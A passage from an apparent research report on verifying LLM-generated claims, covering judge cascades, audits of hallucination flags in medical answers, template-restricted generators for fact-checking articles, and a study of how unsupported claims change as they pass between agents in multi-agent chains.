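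Choosing about the same share of claims at random, instead of by Jev's confidence, cost $2.81 and gave a balanced accuracy of 73.4. The difference in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 495. The saving came from using the expensive model less often, and Jev's confidence added little that the test could detect. Jev gave ten wrong answers with full confidence, and a cascade never sends such claims to the second model. Rao and Callison-Burch's cascades had the same problem, since the second model tended to repeat the first one's confident mistakes.

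A developer might also use a second judge to remove false alarms before a person sees them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a human audit of 606 flagged claims, of which 284 were real hallucinations and 235 were false alarms. The second judge failed to confirm 122 of the false alarms and 50 of the real hallucinations. At three minutes per flag, dropping every flag it didn't confirm would save an editor about six hours on the false alarms alone, but would leave 50 hallucinations in medical answers. It would be safer to use the second verdict to decide which flags to read first.

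The second judge also read 300 claims that the first check had passed, and disputed 11 of them. All 906 judgements cost $6.34 in total. Model calls are so cheap that it matters more to decide which claims a person can safely skip.

### Limiting what the generator may write

A builder can also reduce the need for checking by restricting the generator. The mildest restriction is to have a program insert numbers from the source instead of letting the model retype them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect this to remove most of the misattribution they found. The reader loses nothing, but the generator could still select the wrong entry, such as a standard deviation instead of a mean.

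A fixed template is much stricter. *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes a system entered in a competition to write fact-checking articles from a claim and a set of web pages. A program wrote an opening, a conclusion and one sentence for each page, in the form "According to [website], [sentence from the page]", followed by the page's address. The program used a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, only to check whether the page supported the chosen sentence. If the check failed, the program tried the next sentence.

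The system came second of 11 teams and cited almost every page it was given, but the competition's judge accepted only 30% of its citations, compared with 67% for the winner. The system's sentences came from the pages they cited, so many of these rejections were probably the judge's mistakes, which a string comparison would have avoided. The winner cited 56% of the pages. Galat and Rizoiu suspect it left out citations the judge was likely to reject, but did not test this.

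They also had larger models write the article or just its opening, but every version scored lower than the template. The competition's score was higher for articles with phrases that resembled the reference articles and sentences the small judge would accept, so it is weak evidence of which version people would prefer to read. The researchers acknowledge that the template doesn't produce fluent prose. Choosing sentences for their relevance to the claim also lowered the score, because the judge often rejected them. The template usually quotes one of the first sentences on a page, and a reader may learn little from that sentence about whether the claim is true.

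Another possible rule would allow "therefore", "so" and "because" only when the generator also records a derivation, listing the premises and either a formula or a source sentence that states the link. A program could recalculate the formula and confirm that the sentence exists, but a judge or a person would have to decide whether the sentence supports the link. The table applies these restrictions to the company's source.

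| Restriction | What the generator could write | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations only | "Complaints rose from 120 in April to 150 in May." | The percentage and any comparison between facts |
| Fixed template | Complaints rose by 25%, from 120 in April to 150 in May. | Anything the template's author didn't plan for |
| Inferential words only with a recorded derivation | Complaints rose from 120 to 150, and therefore by 25%. | Explanations that are plausible but have no record |

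Under the last rule, the generator could not write that complaints rose because of the new contractor, but the order of its sentences could still imply it.

The first two restrictions would also exclude the last two sentences of the earlier careful version, on what the figures don't show and how to find out more. The source contains neither, and a template would include them only if its author had foreseen the problem. Strict templates suit routine reports with the same few facts each month, but a report that has to explain something unexpected needs more freedom and more checking.

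### Keeping track of claims between agents

Claims can also change before they reach the final text, when several agents pass them along. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, sent claims through chains of five small models, each of which summarised the previous model's output. They chose claims from FEVER that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts. The models passed on plain text in one condition and a record of the claim, its support status, source, evidence and history in the other. An entailment model compared the final versions with the originals.

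| Chain | Final claims with the same meaning, plain text | With a record | Unsupported share of the final text, plain text | With a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model five times | 63% | 97% | 31% | 2% |
| Five different models | 31% | 96% | 59% | 3% |

The record greatly reduced additions, but the study doesn't show which part of it helped. The models with a record had to put the claim in a separate field, which alone may have encouraged them to copy it. The prompt also asked for a "verified summary" without providing any new evidence, which may have led the plain-text models to add details. Some of the returned records were incomplete, and Mistral, fourth in the mixed chain, returned a complete one only 65% of the time.

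Cao and Dou point out that their system does not verify or block claims. An unsupported claim can reach the last agent word for word, still labelled as unsupported, and a report writer that ignores the label will include it.

Passing claims on unchanged also limits a research agent, which often has to combine several claims to learn anything new. It could combine them in a new record that lists the earlier claims as premises and explains how the conclusion follows from them. In the company example, the 25% figure would have a record that leads back to the two complaint counts, while the claim about the contractor would have premises but no explanation of how it follows from them.
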